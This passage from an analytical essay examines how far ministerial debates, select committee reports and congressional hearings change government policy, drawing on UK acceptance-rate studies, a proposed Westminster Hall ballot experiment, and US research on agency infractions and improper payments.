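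The last condition excludes most of what ministers say in non-binding forums. Kanishka Narayan was not promoting a bill when he replied to the AI safety debate in December 2025, so a judge could not use his speech in this way to interpret a statute. A court might treat such a speech as evidence of the government's policy at the time, but the government could still change the policy.

Campaigners and committees face no such restriction. In 2019 O'Brien told the sub-committee that committees had become more persistent over the previous three or four years, returning to a subject, writing to the department and publishing the replies. A committee could write to Narayan a year after his debate and ask what came of his promise to look further at health advice from chatbots.

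The record can be misleading. Mottram recalled that soon after he took charge of one department, a committee asked him about its strategy and he gave an answer he called "truly pathetic". About three months later the committee announced, to great publicity, that by his own evidence the department had no strategy. Mottram thought the committee should have reported that he was a nincompoop, and his ministers were annoyed because the department did have a strategy.

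Ministers expect to be quoted, which is supposed to hold them to their word but also gives them a reason to avoid firm commitments. Narayan's non-answer on an AI bill is one example. His promise to look further at chatbots will be easy to keep because it commits the department to no particular result. A new government will also feel free to disown even the firmest promises of the previous one.

This influence is easier to trace in public records than a change in a minister's beliefs, but a search of Hansard for quoted promises will turn up a disproportionate number of failures. People seldom quote a promise that a minister has kept without fuss; they quote the ones he seems to be breaking. The researcher also needs to know whether the promise was new. If officials wrote it into the minister's speech because the department already meant to do it, the debate was only the occasion for announcing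 it. A promise that the minister made under questioning, and that appears nowhere in the briefing, would be much better evidence that the debate changed policy.

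## The view that they work only when a binding step could follow

The conditional view holds that a debate or hearing has force in proportion to the binding step that might come next, such as a law, an amendment, a budget cut or a rebellion by the government's own MPs. On this view, Kanishka Narayan can drop his promise to look further at chatbots unless somebody in Parliament can impose a consequence for doing so. Congress has many binding steps available. According to Garvey and Stiff (2023), in *Congress's Authority to Influence and Control Executive Branch Agencies*, it can redesign an agency, set rules for appointing and removing its leaders, and pass a later law to undo what the agency has done. If the conditional view is right, the same speech could change policy one year and achieve nothing the next, depending on what binding step could follow.

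### Warnings and alarms

Feinstein found that US agencies were less likely to repeat failings that had drawn a hearing, and offers a theory of why. When a committee learns that an agency has done something wrong, the committee can ignore the matter or hold a hearing. After a hearing, the agency can comply or refuse. If it refuses, the committee can back down or introduce a bill to punish it. So before calling a hearing, the committee considers whether the agency would expect a bill to follow, and whether the committee itself would like the bill that Congress finally passed.

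The committee uses the hearing to warn the agency, and the members' time and staff it commits suggest that it is serious. The hearing also alerts the rest of Congress, which may never have thought about the agency before. A committee can hold a hearing on its own, but most penalties need the whole of Congress. Feinstein calls this the oversight dilemma. If officials doubt that Congress would follow its committee, they can ignore the committee's warning.

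He illustrates the theory with tyre safety. After failed Firestone tyres caused more than a hundred deaths, Congress passed a law in 2000 that told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to build a defect-reporting system and to require tyre pressure warnings in new cars. In February 2002 a House subcommittee criticised the agency for falling behind on both. Within a year the agency had finished the first phase of the reporting system. It issued the pressure rule in June 2002, but the rule let carmakers monitor a single tyre, and a court threw it out. In September 2004 the agency was still writing a replacement. Since the same hearing covered both delays, the threat was presumably similar, and the different results may reflect how much the agency, whose new leaders were friendly to the industry, stood to lose by meeting each demand.

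Committees often hear about such failings from people with a grievance. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of oversight, which McCubbins later summarised in *Abdication or Delegation?* In "police patrol" oversight, members look for misbehaviour by an agency. In "fire alarm" oversight, they wait for affected groups to complain. Members prefer fire alarms because they take less time and raise problems that constituents care about, so members win credit for fixing them. US law makes it easier for these groups to complain, since agencies must announce that they are considering a new policy, invite comments and explain their decision from the evidence. McCubbins adds that legislators need not master the technical details, only know enough to tell whether the agency is serving their interests. This partly answers the sceptics' objection that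 members know too little.

Complaints about an agency are useless if nobody can act on them. McCubbins borrows the political scientist Barry Weingast's phrase for Congress's power to punish agencies, "the big club behind the door". Officials who know Congress has this power try not to provoke its use. Regulation's 1982 article on the Federal Trade Commission, which Weingast co-wrote, describes a case in which Congress used it. Through the early 1970s the commission had worked closely with a Senate subcommittee that wanted tougher consumer protection. After the 1976 election only two of the subcommittee's six members had served on it before, and the new group was much less keen. The commission had cases under way that it could not quickly drop. Senators attacked it at hearings in September 1979, and over the next two years Congress stopped its planned rules on advertising to children and curbed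 its powers.

The article also argues that hearings are rare when the threat of a binding step works well, but hearings are common. Feinstein counts a median of 221 critical hearings a year in House committees and 82 in Senate committees, and Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, likewise finds far more oversight than scholars had assumed. Either agencies often misjudge how serious a committee is, or many hearings have another purpose. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) point out that answering a fire alarm can help a committee chair look good to interest groups and voters.

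The prospect of a binding step can also influence agencies through routine budgeting. Congress funds agencies through regular spending bills, and a committee report usually accompanies each one. FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* describes the report for the 2027 financial year, which has dozens of paragraphs directing the Food and Drug Administration to send reports, hold briefings or take particular regulatory action, often by a deadline. The paragraphs are not law, but they affect how agencies use their money, because officials who ignored them would soon have to ask the same committee for more.

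### When a minister gives way

On the conditional view, a minister or agency yields when the probability of a binding step, multiplied by what they would lose from it, is greater than what they would lose by yielding.

Suppose a minister rates the harm from losing a vote at 30, counting the bad headlines, the lost clause and the damage to her standing in the party. She rates the harm from giving MPs what they want at 4. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of defeat, the expected harm from refusing is 3, so she refuses. If she thinks the chance is 20%, the expected harm is 6, so she gives way. Her decision changes at about 13%.

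So a threat can work even when the minister would probably win the vote, since she yields at a 20% chance of defeat. Halfteck (2006), in *Legislative Threats*, similarly argues that legislators can use threats to change policy even when they may lack a majority for the law itself. The rule also means that many debates will change the minister's estimate without any visible effect. A debate that raises the chance of defeat from 2% to 10% does not make her yield, although the next debate may then need to raise it by less.

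The minister's response also depends on what MPs ask for. At a 20% chance of defeat, she would accept any request that means a loss to her of less than 6 and refuse one that means a loss of 7. Segerson and Miceli (1997) find a similar result in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* for polluters who bargain with a regulator when a law is possible. In their model of a single firm, some voluntary agreement always benefits both sides, and the amount of pollution the firm agrees to cut depends on how probable the law is. An agreement is less likely with several firms, because each would prefer the others to make the concessions that prevent the law.

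The rule needs correcting because it assumes that yielding removes the risk of defeat. Halfteck describes a legislative threat as including the legislator's promise to drop the law if the target complies. Suppose the minister faces a 20% chance of defeat if she refuses and a 10% chance if she yields, because some MPs want the whole policy scrapped. Yielding then lowers her risk by only ten percentage points. That reduction is worth 3 to her, less than the 4 she would lose by yielding, so she refuses. Campaigners who will never be satisfied therefore have less influence than the same number who would accept a concession.

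A company can also spend money to make the law less likely. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) models the probability of the threatened law as depending partly on lobbying. With the same figures as before, the law would cost a company 30 and a concession would cost 4. If the company could cut the chance of the law from 20% to 5% by spending 2 on lobbyists, its total expected cost would be 3.5. That is less than the cost of the concession, so it would hire the lobbyists.

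### How a debate changes the odds

A Westminster Hall debate can change a minister's estimate of how MPs would act in a binding vote. The whips, the MPs who manage her party's votes, may have heard a few complaints in private without knowing how many MPs share them. Speaking in public also commits MPs a little, because constituents and journalists can ask why they spoke against a policy and then voted for it.

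The number of government rebels needed for a defeat depends on the size of the majority. If every opposition MP votes against the government, it takes 21 rebels to defeat a government with a majority of 40 and 81 to defeat one with a majority of 160. Whips learn little when opposition MPs denounce the policy, because they already expect it. They should raise their estimate of the risk of defeat considerably if a dozen government MPs criticise the policy, or if an opposition spokesperson offers to support the critics' amendment.

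On this view, agreement between parties is evidence of how MPs would vote, whereas in the home battery example it was evidence about the fire risk. It could therefore influence a minister who is certain the MPs are wrong.

A debate can also backfire if only a few MPs attend, because a minister who was worried about the issue can then stop worrying. A revolt in a binding vote is a much stronger signal, even when it fails, because rebels risk their careers. The Conservative rebellion of March 2020 over the Chinese company Huawei's part in British 5G networks may have sent such a signal.

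Halfteck lists legislators' prior commitments and their reputation among the things that make a threat credible. If a committee announces every year that it will legislate "if nothing changes" and never does, witnesses will probably worry less about the threat.

### Predictions that could tell the views apart

If the conditional view is correct, debates should have more effect when the government has a small majority. Sceptics expect little effect whatever the majority. People who think debates work by informing ministers have no obvious reason to expect a difference, because losing seats does not change what ministers know. Comparing governments is difficult because one with a small majority may avoid bold plans and so have less to concede. A better test would follow the same ministers as their majority shrinks. Theresa May lost her majority in June 2017 but kept many of her ministers, so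 a researcher could compare their replies to debates before and after.

Debates should also matter more when a bill on the subject is already before the house. British governments control most of the Commons' time, so a backbencher has little prospect of forcing a vote that changes the law unless there is a bill to amend. Ministers who are drafting a bill are probably also more open to information, which would produce the same pattern. But after the bill passes, officials can still use information to write regulations and guidance, while backbenchers can no longer amend the bill. If concessions stop as soon as it becomes law, the threat of an amendment is the better explanation.

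The last prediction is that a committee's influence depends on whom it agrees with. A committee whose views are far from its chamber's cannot easily threaten anyone, because members may rewrite its bill before they pass it. Terry Moe, the critic of congressional dominance, made the same point about the long process between a subcommittee's threat and a finished law. A hearing might also prompt Congress to pass something the committee dislikes more than the agency's behaviour. Feinstein finds that committees hold more hearings when their views are close to the chamber's, though this does not show that those hearings achieve more. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, agreement with the decision-maker is what matters for a committee that wants to inform. A committee that agrees with the minister but not with the House should therefore advise well but threaten poorly, and the reverse should hold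 for one that agrees with the House but not with the minister. Researchers could test this by looking for cases of each.

McCubbins notes that an American agency can avoid being overruled by pleasing just one chamber of Congress or the president, who can veto a bill. *Regulatory Regimes, Agency Actions, and the Conditional Nature of Congressional Influence* (Shipan, 2004) presents a theory, tested on the Food and Drug Administration, in which different politicians constrain an agency at different times. Hearings should therefore have less force when the two chambers and the president disagree, however angry the committee is.

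### A company no law can easily reach

A company based abroad is a hard case for this view. Suppose a British select committee criticises the foreign maker of a chat app, which has users in Britain but no staff, office or bank account there. Parliament could pass a law, but a regulator would struggle to collect a fine. If the company still changes the app after the hearing, something other than the threat of a law seems to have persuaded it.

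Parliament could still act indirectly by ordering app stores to remove the product, or banks to stop handling payments for it, since those firms have offices in Britain. The most the company could then lose is its British business. If that business is worth 6 on the scale used above and the chance of such a law is 5%, the expected loss is 0.3. That is enough to get a paragraph added to the help pages but unlikely to prompt a redesign.

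Feinstein borrows an idea from research on economic sanctions between countries: coercion tends to work when the two sides already want nearly the same thing, because the target gives up little by complying. A foreign company might well agree to a small change it had already partly planned. This fits easily with the conditional view, but a sceptic would say the company would have made the change anyway.

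If the company instead redesigns the app for everyone, at a cost of 4, the rule as stated has failed. A defender could reply that the company was really worried about the European Union or the US Congress, whose members might copy the idea. This may be true, and company emails could confirm it. But one can always imagine a threat from some legislature, so the defender should say in advance which binding step the company feared and how likely it was.

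### Persuasion without a threat

One objection to this view is that information alone can change a minister's mind. If MPs convince her that a home battery is likely to cause house fires, she may order a recall to prevent them, even if her government has a majority of 200 and no bill is expected.

A defender of the conditional view can fit this into the formula by saying that the information changed how much the minister would lose by yielding. A recall that would have been a loss of 4 to her when she thought the battery safe might be a gain of 2 once she thinks it dangerous, so she acts even if the chance of defeat is zero. This is right, but it means that debates can work even when no binding step could follow. The conditional view then explains only how MPs get things that ministers do not want to give, and other explanations have to cover the rest.

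The defender's better reply is that departments receive far more warnings than anyone can read, and a minister may look properly at a particular warning because she might lose a vote over it. The threat would then explain why she considered the evidence, and the evidence would explain her decision. McGrath (2012), in *Congressional Oversight Hearings and Policy Control*, observes that theories of legislative control imply that hearings are sometimes superfluous. The threat of a vote can also be superfluous when a minister is already looking for advice.

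Embarrassment is harder to reconcile with the conditional view. Feinstein concedes that officials may give way just to avoid a public scolding at the next hearing, and that his comparison of agency failings cannot identify the mechanism. Embarrassment can't simply be treated as part of the threat of a binding step, because an embarrassed minister may face no such step. If any unpleasantness counts as a threat, no evidence could disprove the conditional view, and it would no longer conflict with Friedrich's account of officials who changed plans because they expected questions.

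The minister's papers could show which of these explanations is right. If she still thinks the battery is safe and her file contains a note from the whips about a coming vote, she gave way to a threat. If no vote is expected and her officials have revised their estimate of the fire risk, the debate persuaded her. If the file contains neither a whips' note nor a revised estimate, but a press officer has warned that the next hearing will be televised, embarrassment is the most likely cause.

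## Whether the British government does what select committees recommend

Departments rarely publish the papers that would show why a minister gave way, so most research on influence starts by comparing select committees' recommendations with the official replies and counting how often the government agreed.

### Counting recommendations

For *Selective Influence* (2011), Meg Russell and Meghan Benton of University College London's Constitution Unit studied the work of seven departmental committees in the Commons between 1997 and 2010. They recorded what kind of action each recommendation to central government called for and whether the change was small, medium or large. They scored the government's reply on a scale from outright rejection to outright acceptance, and checked separately whether the government ever did what the committee wanted. They also analysed press coverage and interviewed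 56 people, including committee chairs, members and staff, and civil servants, according to Caygill's *An Assessment of Post-Legislative Scrutiny Recommendations in the UK Parliament*, which borrows their scales.

The Commons' select committees probably published almost 1,500 reports in those years, according to *House of Commons select committees influence policy by 'generating fear'*, a summary from the Nuffield Foundation, the charity that funded the work. The reports contained nearly 40,000 recommendations and conclusions, about 19,000 of them aimed at central government. Only about a fifth concerned flagship policies, and around 40% asked for a small change or for the government to carry on as it was.

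Departments accepted about 40% of the recommendations. They carried out about 44% of the recommendations whose outcome Russell and Benton could measure, which suggests that they sometimes acted on ones they had not accepted. Small requests succeeded more often than large ones, but the government still carried out around a third of the calls for significant policy change. Sceptics have difficulty explaining that last figure, since they would expect a government to reject any major change it had not already planned.

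It also fits poorly with the conditional view, because Labour won a majority of at least 66 at each general election from 1997 to 2005, so ministers seldom had to fear losing a vote in the Commons. However, their own MPs rebelled often enough to make some threats believable.

Benton's example of a committee working on a large question is the ban on smoking in enclosed public places in England. She says a committee can act as "a tipping point in a debate", as the Health Committee did in 2005. Ministers had introduced a bill that would have still allowed smoking in private clubs and in pubs that served no food. The committee called for a ban without these exemptions, and its members proposed an amendment. The government gave its MPs a free vote, and in February 2006 the Commons chose the fuller ban by 384 to 184.

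Ireland had banned smoking in pubs in 2004 and the Scottish Parliament had already passed a ban, so the idea did not come from the committee. The committee assembled the case against the exemptions just when MPs could vote to remove them. Without the bill, it would have had a persuasive report and a government whose election manifesto promised something weaker. The best-known success in the study therefore fits the conditional view rather well, even if the overall figures do not.

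### How much of the forty per cent is influence

Suppose the government accepts 40 of a committee's 100 recommendations, but officials were going to carry out 25 of those 40 anyway. The committee influenced only the other 15, so crediting it with all 40 overstates its influence by a factor of more than two and a half.

Twenty-five is an invented number, but the real one could plausibly be that high. Officials giving evidence tell a committee about their plans, and the committee may then recommend those plans. Campaigners take the same proposal to the department and the committee in the same month. Committees also add trivial recommendations that they know ministers will accept.

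Acceptance counts also miss some influence. The department might never carry out four of the 15 changes it agreed to because of the committee, which leaves 11. Two years later, a new minister might find the report and adopt five of the 60 proposals that her predecessor rejected. Officials might also have fixed three problems that members kept raising while the committee was still hearing witnesses, so the report left them out. The committee would then have brought about 19 changes, only 11 of which are among the 40 acceptances.

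Russell and Benton checked which recommendations the government carried out as well as which it accepted. This identifies broken promises and some recommendations that the government first rejected but later adopted. It does not show how many of the changes the government would have made anyway, and nobody seems to have measured that for British committees.

A researcher could use the written evidence to roughly estimate how much a committee's endorsement affects whether the government adopts a proposal. People who submit evidence usually ask for something, and the committee endorses some of their proposals and leaves out others. If the government later adopted 40% of the endorsed proposals and 25% of comparable ones that the committee left out, the estimated effect would be 15 percentage points. This estimate would be more likely to overstate the effect than understate it, because committees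 probably prefer more sensible or popular proposals, which the government is more likely to adopt anyway.

Russell and Benton estimate that select committees make about 1,450 recommendations to central government a year. Even if only 15% of these led to changes, the result would be worthwhile, with more than 200 changes a year, though most would be small.

### Asking for less

Caygill applied the same approach to a narrower kind of inquiry, in which a committee reviews how an existing Act is working. Committees of the two Houses carried out 20 full inquiries of this kind between 2005 and 2017. Caygill split up recommendations that asked for several things at once, which gave a total of 504. The government accepted 39% in full or in part, almost the same share as in *Selective Influence*. It rejected 36% and did not respond to 10%.

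The average conceals a steep slope, which appears when Caygill sorts the recommendations by how much they asked for.

| What the committee asked for | Accepted in full or in part |
|---|---|
| Nothing new (support for existing policy or law) | 64% |
| Information, guidance or a review | 53% |
| A pause, a pilot, more resources or a change in practice | 44% |
| A change of policy, new regulations or a minor amendment to an Act | 27% |
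| A substantial amendment or the repeal of particular clauses | 17% |
| A new Act, or the repeal of all or part of an old one | 0% |

The bottom row rests on only seven recommendations, six of which the government rejected. In the top row, the government accepted only 64% of the sentences praising what it was already doing, rather than the 100% one would expect, presumably because departments often don't reply to praise. An acceptance rate therefore partly measures how thoroughly officials respond.

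A committee can raise its acceptance rate by changing what it asks for, without becoming more persuasive. If half its recommendations ask for reviews or guidance and half for pilots and changes in practice, these figures imply that the government will accept about 48%. If half ask for new regulations and half for substantial amendments, it will accept about 22%. A minister may well have made a bigger concession to the second committee, despite accepting a smaller share of its recommendations.

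Committees do ask for little. Two in five of Caygill's recommendations called for small action or none, and only 79 of the 504 called for any change to legislation, although the inquiries were meant to review legislation. Caygill suspected that committees were choosing recommendations the government was likely to accept. The five parliamentary clerks he interviewed gave other reasons. They said that members weaken recommendations so that everyone on the committee can agree to them (all 20 reports were unanimous), and that the evidence is sometimes too thin to support more than a call for further research. They also said that committees sometimes consider how the government is likely to respond, but make a recommendation anyway if they think it important.

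Caygill also found that the government was more likely to reject recommendations from committees with an opposition chair, even after controlling for the strength of the recommendations. This suggests that ministers see these committees' reports partly as political moves by the other side, rather than judging the advice only on its merits.

Caygill reports a much lower success rate for large requests than Russell and Benton, who found that a third of significant changes went through. Caygill recorded only the government's first reply, whereas Russell and Benton also looked at what it did later, so only they count a change that ministers rejected and then quietly made as a success. Caygill's committees were also asking ministers to reopen Acts, which takes up parliamentary time that the government would rather use for new bills.

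Earlier researchers had the same difficulty measuring committees' influence. Caygill cites David Hawes, who found in 1993 that the government had accepted 60% of the environmental policy recommendations he studied, but concluded that committees' influence could take a long time and was not always visible. Hindmoor, Larkin and Kennon looked beyond the government's replies and checked whether the Education Committee's proposals from 1997 to 2005 had appeared in legislation. They found examples, but no clear pattern.

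### Late replies and newer counts

Russell and Benton's data stop in 2010, just as MPs began to elect the chairs and members of committees instead of leaving the choice to the whips. *Enhancing the Scrutiny Role of Select Committees* (Peckham, Dacre and colleagues, 2022) reports that attendance has risen since then and that committees get more media attention. Either change might have made ministers listen more, but nobody seems to have repeated Russell and Benton's count across the departmental committees.

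The evidence for 2025 and 2026 consists of scattered single cases. Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary documents, covers a July 2026 report in which a Commons committee complained that the government had accepted only 6 of its 36 recommendations on helping small businesses. Ministers had mostly pointed to schemes they were already running. That rate of 17% is far below 40%, but committees have more reason to publicise a bad response than an ordinary one, so such cases are weak evidence of the average.

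The tally can also depend on the source. In March 2025 the government responded to a report on official statistics that the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee had published ten months earlier. According to Wired-Gov's *Government and UKSA accept PACAC recommendations on statistics* (2025), ministers accepted four of the recommendations. Dunton (2025), in *Ministers reject MPs’ proposals on cross-department data sharing*, led with the three main proposals they had rejected. Ministers said they were working on something more comprehensive than the committee had proposed. If they deliver it, researchers will have to decide whether to count the committee's work as a success.

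Many replies arrive too late to be much use, because the department may no longer be able to change its plans. In February 2026 the Environmental Audit Committee complained that the housing department had not answered a single report within two months during the previous parliament. The department's replies were 5.8 months late on average, according to Beyond the Vote. In June an MP told the Commons that the health department was two months overdue in answering her committee's report on cosmetic procedures. The Chair replied that the two-month rule was a "long-standing and well-understood convention", according to Westminster Brief's *Point of Order*.

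In September 2019 the House of Commons Liaison Committee, made up of the select committee chairs, published a review of how well the select committee system was working. It asked every department to report to its committee each year on what had become of past recommendations. It also promised to watch for late or poor replies over the next 12 months and to refer persistent offenders to the Leader of the House, who is a member of the government. A general election came three months later, and the complaints of 2026 suggest that late and poor replies continued after it.

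The Public Accounts Committee already gets something like a yearly account of what has happened to its recommendations. In 2010 the Commons passed a motion from the committee's chair, Margaret Hodge, calling on ministers to carry out the recommendations they accept and to explain any they have not carried out within a year. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes Progress Report* is now in its 22nd edition and still follows up recommendations from the 2017–19 session. In the early 2010s, departments formally accepted nearly 90% of the committee's recommendations, more than twice the rate for departmental committees. Help from auditors probably explains part of the difference. But the committee also examines how well officials spend money rather than the merits of a policy, and a department can concede a good deal about its accounting without changing its policy.

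In 2020 the Health and Social Care Committee tried another way of checking, by setting up a panel of independent experts to grade the government on its own commitments, beginning with those on maternity, mental health and cancer services and the health workforce. Peckham and colleagues, several of whom sat on the panel, say nobody had systematically graded a department in this way before. The panel judges whether a commitment was specific enough to measure as well as whether the department kept it, which ought to make vague promises less attractive. Its grades don't measure the committee's influence, because the commitments are the government's own and some date from long before any inquiry.

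### What insiders say about fear

Russell and Benton concluded that committees might have most of their influence in ways other than recommendations. They listed seven, including drawing evidence together, changing ministers' priorities and improving openness between departments. They thought the most important was "generating fear". Officials told the researchers that they consider how a decision would look if a committee exposed it, and change the policy accordingly.

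These interviews are the best direct evidence for anticipated reactions to a forum that cannot bind anyone, because the interviewees were describing committees, not votes. But interview accounts can be unreliable. Committee members and staff like to believe that departments fear them, and civil servants may find it easier to remember worrying about a committee than to name a policy they changed as a result. The study doesn't count these changes. Benton calls this form of influence "largely invisible", which is probably true but also means that no count can contradict it.

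Committees published about 110 reports a year over the period. Seventeen committees shadow a department, so even if they wrote all the reports, each department would face an average of six or seven a year. A large department runs hundreds of programmes, and most will never feature in a report. An official weighing the odds should therefore worry much more about policies that might produce victims or headlines than about a dull programme that quietly wastes money. Russell and Benton's warning that committees sometimes veer towards "ambulance chasing" also suggests this.

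The Institute for Government's 2015 study examined the Defence Committee, the Home Affairs Committee and the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a temporary body of MPs and peers, during the 2010–15 parliament. It suggests that committees can have more influence through predictable scrutiny and "pester power". A department that knows the committee will ask the same question again next spring has a reason to act before then, even on a dull programme. The study also found that an inquiry can bring about changes before the committee writes its report. Counts of recommendations miss these changes.

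The study argued that committees were too quick to fall back on their formal powers and should put more effort into building expertise and good relationships. It found the relationship between the Ministry of Defence and the Defence Committee particularly unproductive. Some interviewees complained that committees and departments treated each other as "the enemy". The defence case suggests that, past a certain point, officials who feel under attack concentrate on defending themselves. This would be surprising if fear were the main way committees influence policy, because a hostile relationship should then work fairly well.

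The banking commission had an advantage over the other two because it published its final report in June 2013, while a banking bill was before Parliament, and several of its members could press for amendments in the Lords. Ministers wrote some of its main proposals into the bill, including a stricter regime for senior bankers. As with smoking, a committee won a major change when Parliament was soon to vote on the issue.

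### Westminster Hall and the backbenches

Much less is known about the effect of debates. No study appears to have measured how often Westminster Hall debates, backbench debates in the main chamber or petition debates influence government policy, although the UK Parliament's guide to Westminster Hall debates lists this as one of their aims.

The limited research available describes the experience of taking part. MPs in Westminster Hall sit close to the minister, with the public within touching distance and no screen between them. According to PSA Parliaments, an academic blog, MPs value being able to "look the minister in the eye", and ministers can come under considerable pressure in high-profile debates. Regular participants also say the etiquette is kinder than in the main chamber. This setting may make it harder for a minister to be dismissive, but it may also make it easier to express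 sympathy without promising anything.

Defending its share of parliamentary time towards the end of the 2010–15 parliament, the Backbench Business Committee said academic research showed that its debates had changed government policy, and gave funding for the BBC World Service as an example, according to UK Parliament's *Steps to restrict backbench power must be resisted*. MPs debated cuts to the World Service in May 2011, and the next month the foreign secretary found about £2 million a year more for it. But the Foreign Affairs Committee had published a report against the cuts in April. Either the debate or the report may have tipped the decision, and outsiders can't tell which did. MPs can also vote on motions in the main chamber, so a success there would not prove that Westminster Hall debates work.

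Parallel Parliament's *Sittings in Westminster Hall Debate* (2015) records one MP saying that he had used Westminster Hall extensively, usually to debate the future of his local hospital, and that he was still campaigning. A list of his debates would not show whether he had been holding off a closure for years or getting nowhere.

### Using the ballot as an experiment

Westminster Hall is especially useful for research because a random ballot selects some of its debates. The Electoral Reform Society's *What is a Westminster Hall debate?* explains that MPs can apply for 30, 60 or 90 minutes. On average, the subjects that lose the ballot matter as much to the government, and are as much in the news, as those that win. Comparing the two groups avoids the selection effect, because the same kind of MP chose both.

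The researcher would have to leave out debates that are not chosen by ballot. These include petition debates, backbench business debates and one 90-minute slot on Tuesday mornings, which the Backbench Business Committee fills, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 18th December 2025* (2025). The researcher would then have to obtain the losing applications from the Speaker's Office. They should compare winners and losers within the same week and the same length of debate, since more MPs may compete for the longer slots.

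The harder part is knowing what each MP wanted. Debate titles are deliberately neutral, and one like "AI safety" could cover many different requests. A researcher could not work out every MP's request from the speeches, because only the winners would have given speeches. So MPs would need to write down one concrete request when they applied, before they knew the result. A year later, people who did not know which applications had won would check whether the government had done what each MP asked.

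MPs who lose and apply again would shrink the difference between the groups. Suppose a debate raises the chance of getting the change from 20% to 25%, but 40% of the losers get their debate later in the year. Those losers then have the same 25% chance as the winners, so the gap between the groups shrinks from five percentage points to three. The researcher can recover the true effect by dividing three by 0.6, the share of losers who never got a debate. But a three-point gap is much harder to distinguish from chance. Detecting it would take about 3,000 applications in each group, compared with 1,100 if no loser tried again.

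The ballot fills about 300 slots a year, so 3,000 winners would take a decade. A shorter study with 300 in each group would probably still detect a big effect, such as a rise from 20% to 30%, provided few losers got a second chance. It could also use outcomes that come sooner and more often than a change of policy, such as a meeting with the minister or new guidance from the department.

Two MPs may enter the same subject in the same week. If either wins, the subject gets its debate, so the researcher should count the two entries as one winning subject. Subjects that more MPs enter are more likely to win, so the comparison has to allow for the number of entries on each.

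Comparing subjects that won the ballot with those that lost would detect one kind of anticipated reaction. Once the result is out, officials have to prepare a speech on the winning subject and may fix a problem while doing so, but they don't prepare speeches on the losing subjects. The comparison would miss the general caution of officials who know that any subject might come up.

Petitions offer a weaker version of the same idea. A petition that closes with 98,000 signatures, just short of the threshold for a debate, is about as popular as one that closes with 102,000. Both have had a written reply, which the government gives at 10,000, so a large difference in what happens to them afterwards would suggest that the debate had an effect. But campaigners can see the total on the website, and those who pass the threshold in the last week are probably better organised than those who fall just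 short. Better organised campaigns may also do more to change a minister's mind in other ways. Few petitions finish near the threshold, and the Petitions Committee can choose to debate one that never reached it.

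## Whether hearings and resolutions move agencies in Washington and the Commission in Brussels

Congress does not choose its hearings at random, so American researchers have had to find other ways to compare the issues legislators discussed with those they left alone. Feinstein used thousands of complaints about agencies and concluded that hearings often get results. The political scientists Pamela Ban and Seth Hill tracked a single failing that nearly everyone in Congress wants to reduce, and concluded that hearings achieve rather little.

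### Complaints that come back

Feinstein compiled a list of problems from 1991 to 2012 that Congress might reasonably have held hearings about, including those it ignored. He drew on critical editorials in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, the annual lists of management problems from Congress's audit office, and reports by inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies. The inspectors general supplied more than four-fifths of the 14,431 entries, which he calls infractions. He labelled each one with an agency and one of 42 subjects, such as procurement or leniency towards a regulated industry. An infraction counted as having had a hearing if Congress held one on the same agency and subject within twelve months. It counted as recurring if the same agency and subject came up again in the twelve months after that.

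Simply comparing the problems that Congress asked about with those it didn't would mislead. In January 2002 the inspector general criticised the tyre safety regulator for deciding inconsistently when to recall products, and recommended that its analysts check one another's work. The regulator complied without any prompting from Congress, but it had only about eight analysts, so the change was easy. The defect-reporting system that Congress did ask about was a much bigger job. The comparison would understate the effect of hearings if committees tend to choose hard problems like that one, and overstate it if they choose easy ones.

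Feinstein therefore paired each infraction that had a hearing with one that did not, from the same two-year Congress and on the same subject. He matched the two as closely as he could on nine other features, including newspaper attention, the agency's function and the political distance between the agency, the committee and the chamber.

Agency infractions that had a hearing recurred 33.3% of the time, compared with 40.9% for the others, a relative difference of 18.5%. Agencies commit about 656 infractions a year, of which 239 recur the next year, and hearings prevent an estimated 47 more from recurring. The reduction was largest for complaints that had come up only once in a year, where a hearing cut the predicted chance of recurrence from 33% to 25%.

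Feinstein measured complaints, which can differ from agency conduct. An inspector general might stop writing about a problem because a committee has taken it over, and the infraction would then disappear from the data even though the agency had changed nothing. The categories are also broad, so a new procurement scandal at the same agency counts as the return of an old one. That error probably affects both groups equally and makes hearings look less effective than they are.

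The more serious weakness is that none of the eleven features Feinstein used to match the pairs measures how hard a problem is to fix. A chair who wants to claim credit quickly has a reason to pick a problem the agency can fix quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that easy problems recur 20% of the time and hard ones 60%. Feinstein's whole result would then appear even if hearings had no influence, provided that about 67% of the problems that got hearings were easy, against about 48% of the others. Committees would have to be fairly good at spotting easy problems, even among problems of the same type and prominence. That is possible, but it seems unlikely to account for all of the gap.

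### Payments that should not have gone out

*Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) avoids the problem of counting complaints by using improper payments, which are payments the government should not have made or made in the wrong amount. Examples include unemployment benefit paid to a fraudster and a powered wheelchair that Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people, covered without the right authorisation. Improper payments came to $247 billion in the 2022 financial year.

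They are a good measure because a share of spending can be compared across agencies and years. Members of both parties want to reduce them, which also makes them a favourable test of hearings. Congress has passed five laws on the subject and held about 80 hearings between the 2003 and 2021 financial years.

Ban and Hill collected improper payment rates for 2000 to 2021, partly by hunting through archived versions of agencies' websites for old financial reports. They found the hearings by searching titles, summaries and subject listings for phrases such as "payment error", and noted which agencies had sent a witness. Then they estimated an equation that, in words, looks like this:

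improper payment rate = the agency's usual level + the general level that year + β × (hearing this year) + γ × (years since the last hearing)

The agency's usual level matters because some agencies have persistently high error rates. The Treasury, for example, has made errors on more than one dollar in five, mainly because the tax authority struggles to check claims for a credit aimed at low-paid workers. The general level accounts for anything that affects all agencies at once, such as a new law. After accounting for both, β is the change in the year of the hearing, and γ is the change for each year afterwards. If hearings work, γ should be negative.

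Ban and Hill estimated the effect in several other ways as well, and the answers differ.

| How they estimated the effect | What happened to the improper payment rate |
|---|---|
| Steady change, by agency | Fell about 0.1 percentage points a year |
| Steady change, by programme within agencies | Fell about 0.17 points a year |
| Single lasting shift after a hearing | 1.5 points lower on average |
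| Separate effect for each year | Higher in the hearing year and the next, then falling in years two to four |
| Comparisons with already-questioned agencies removed | No substantial effect, with a wide margin of error |

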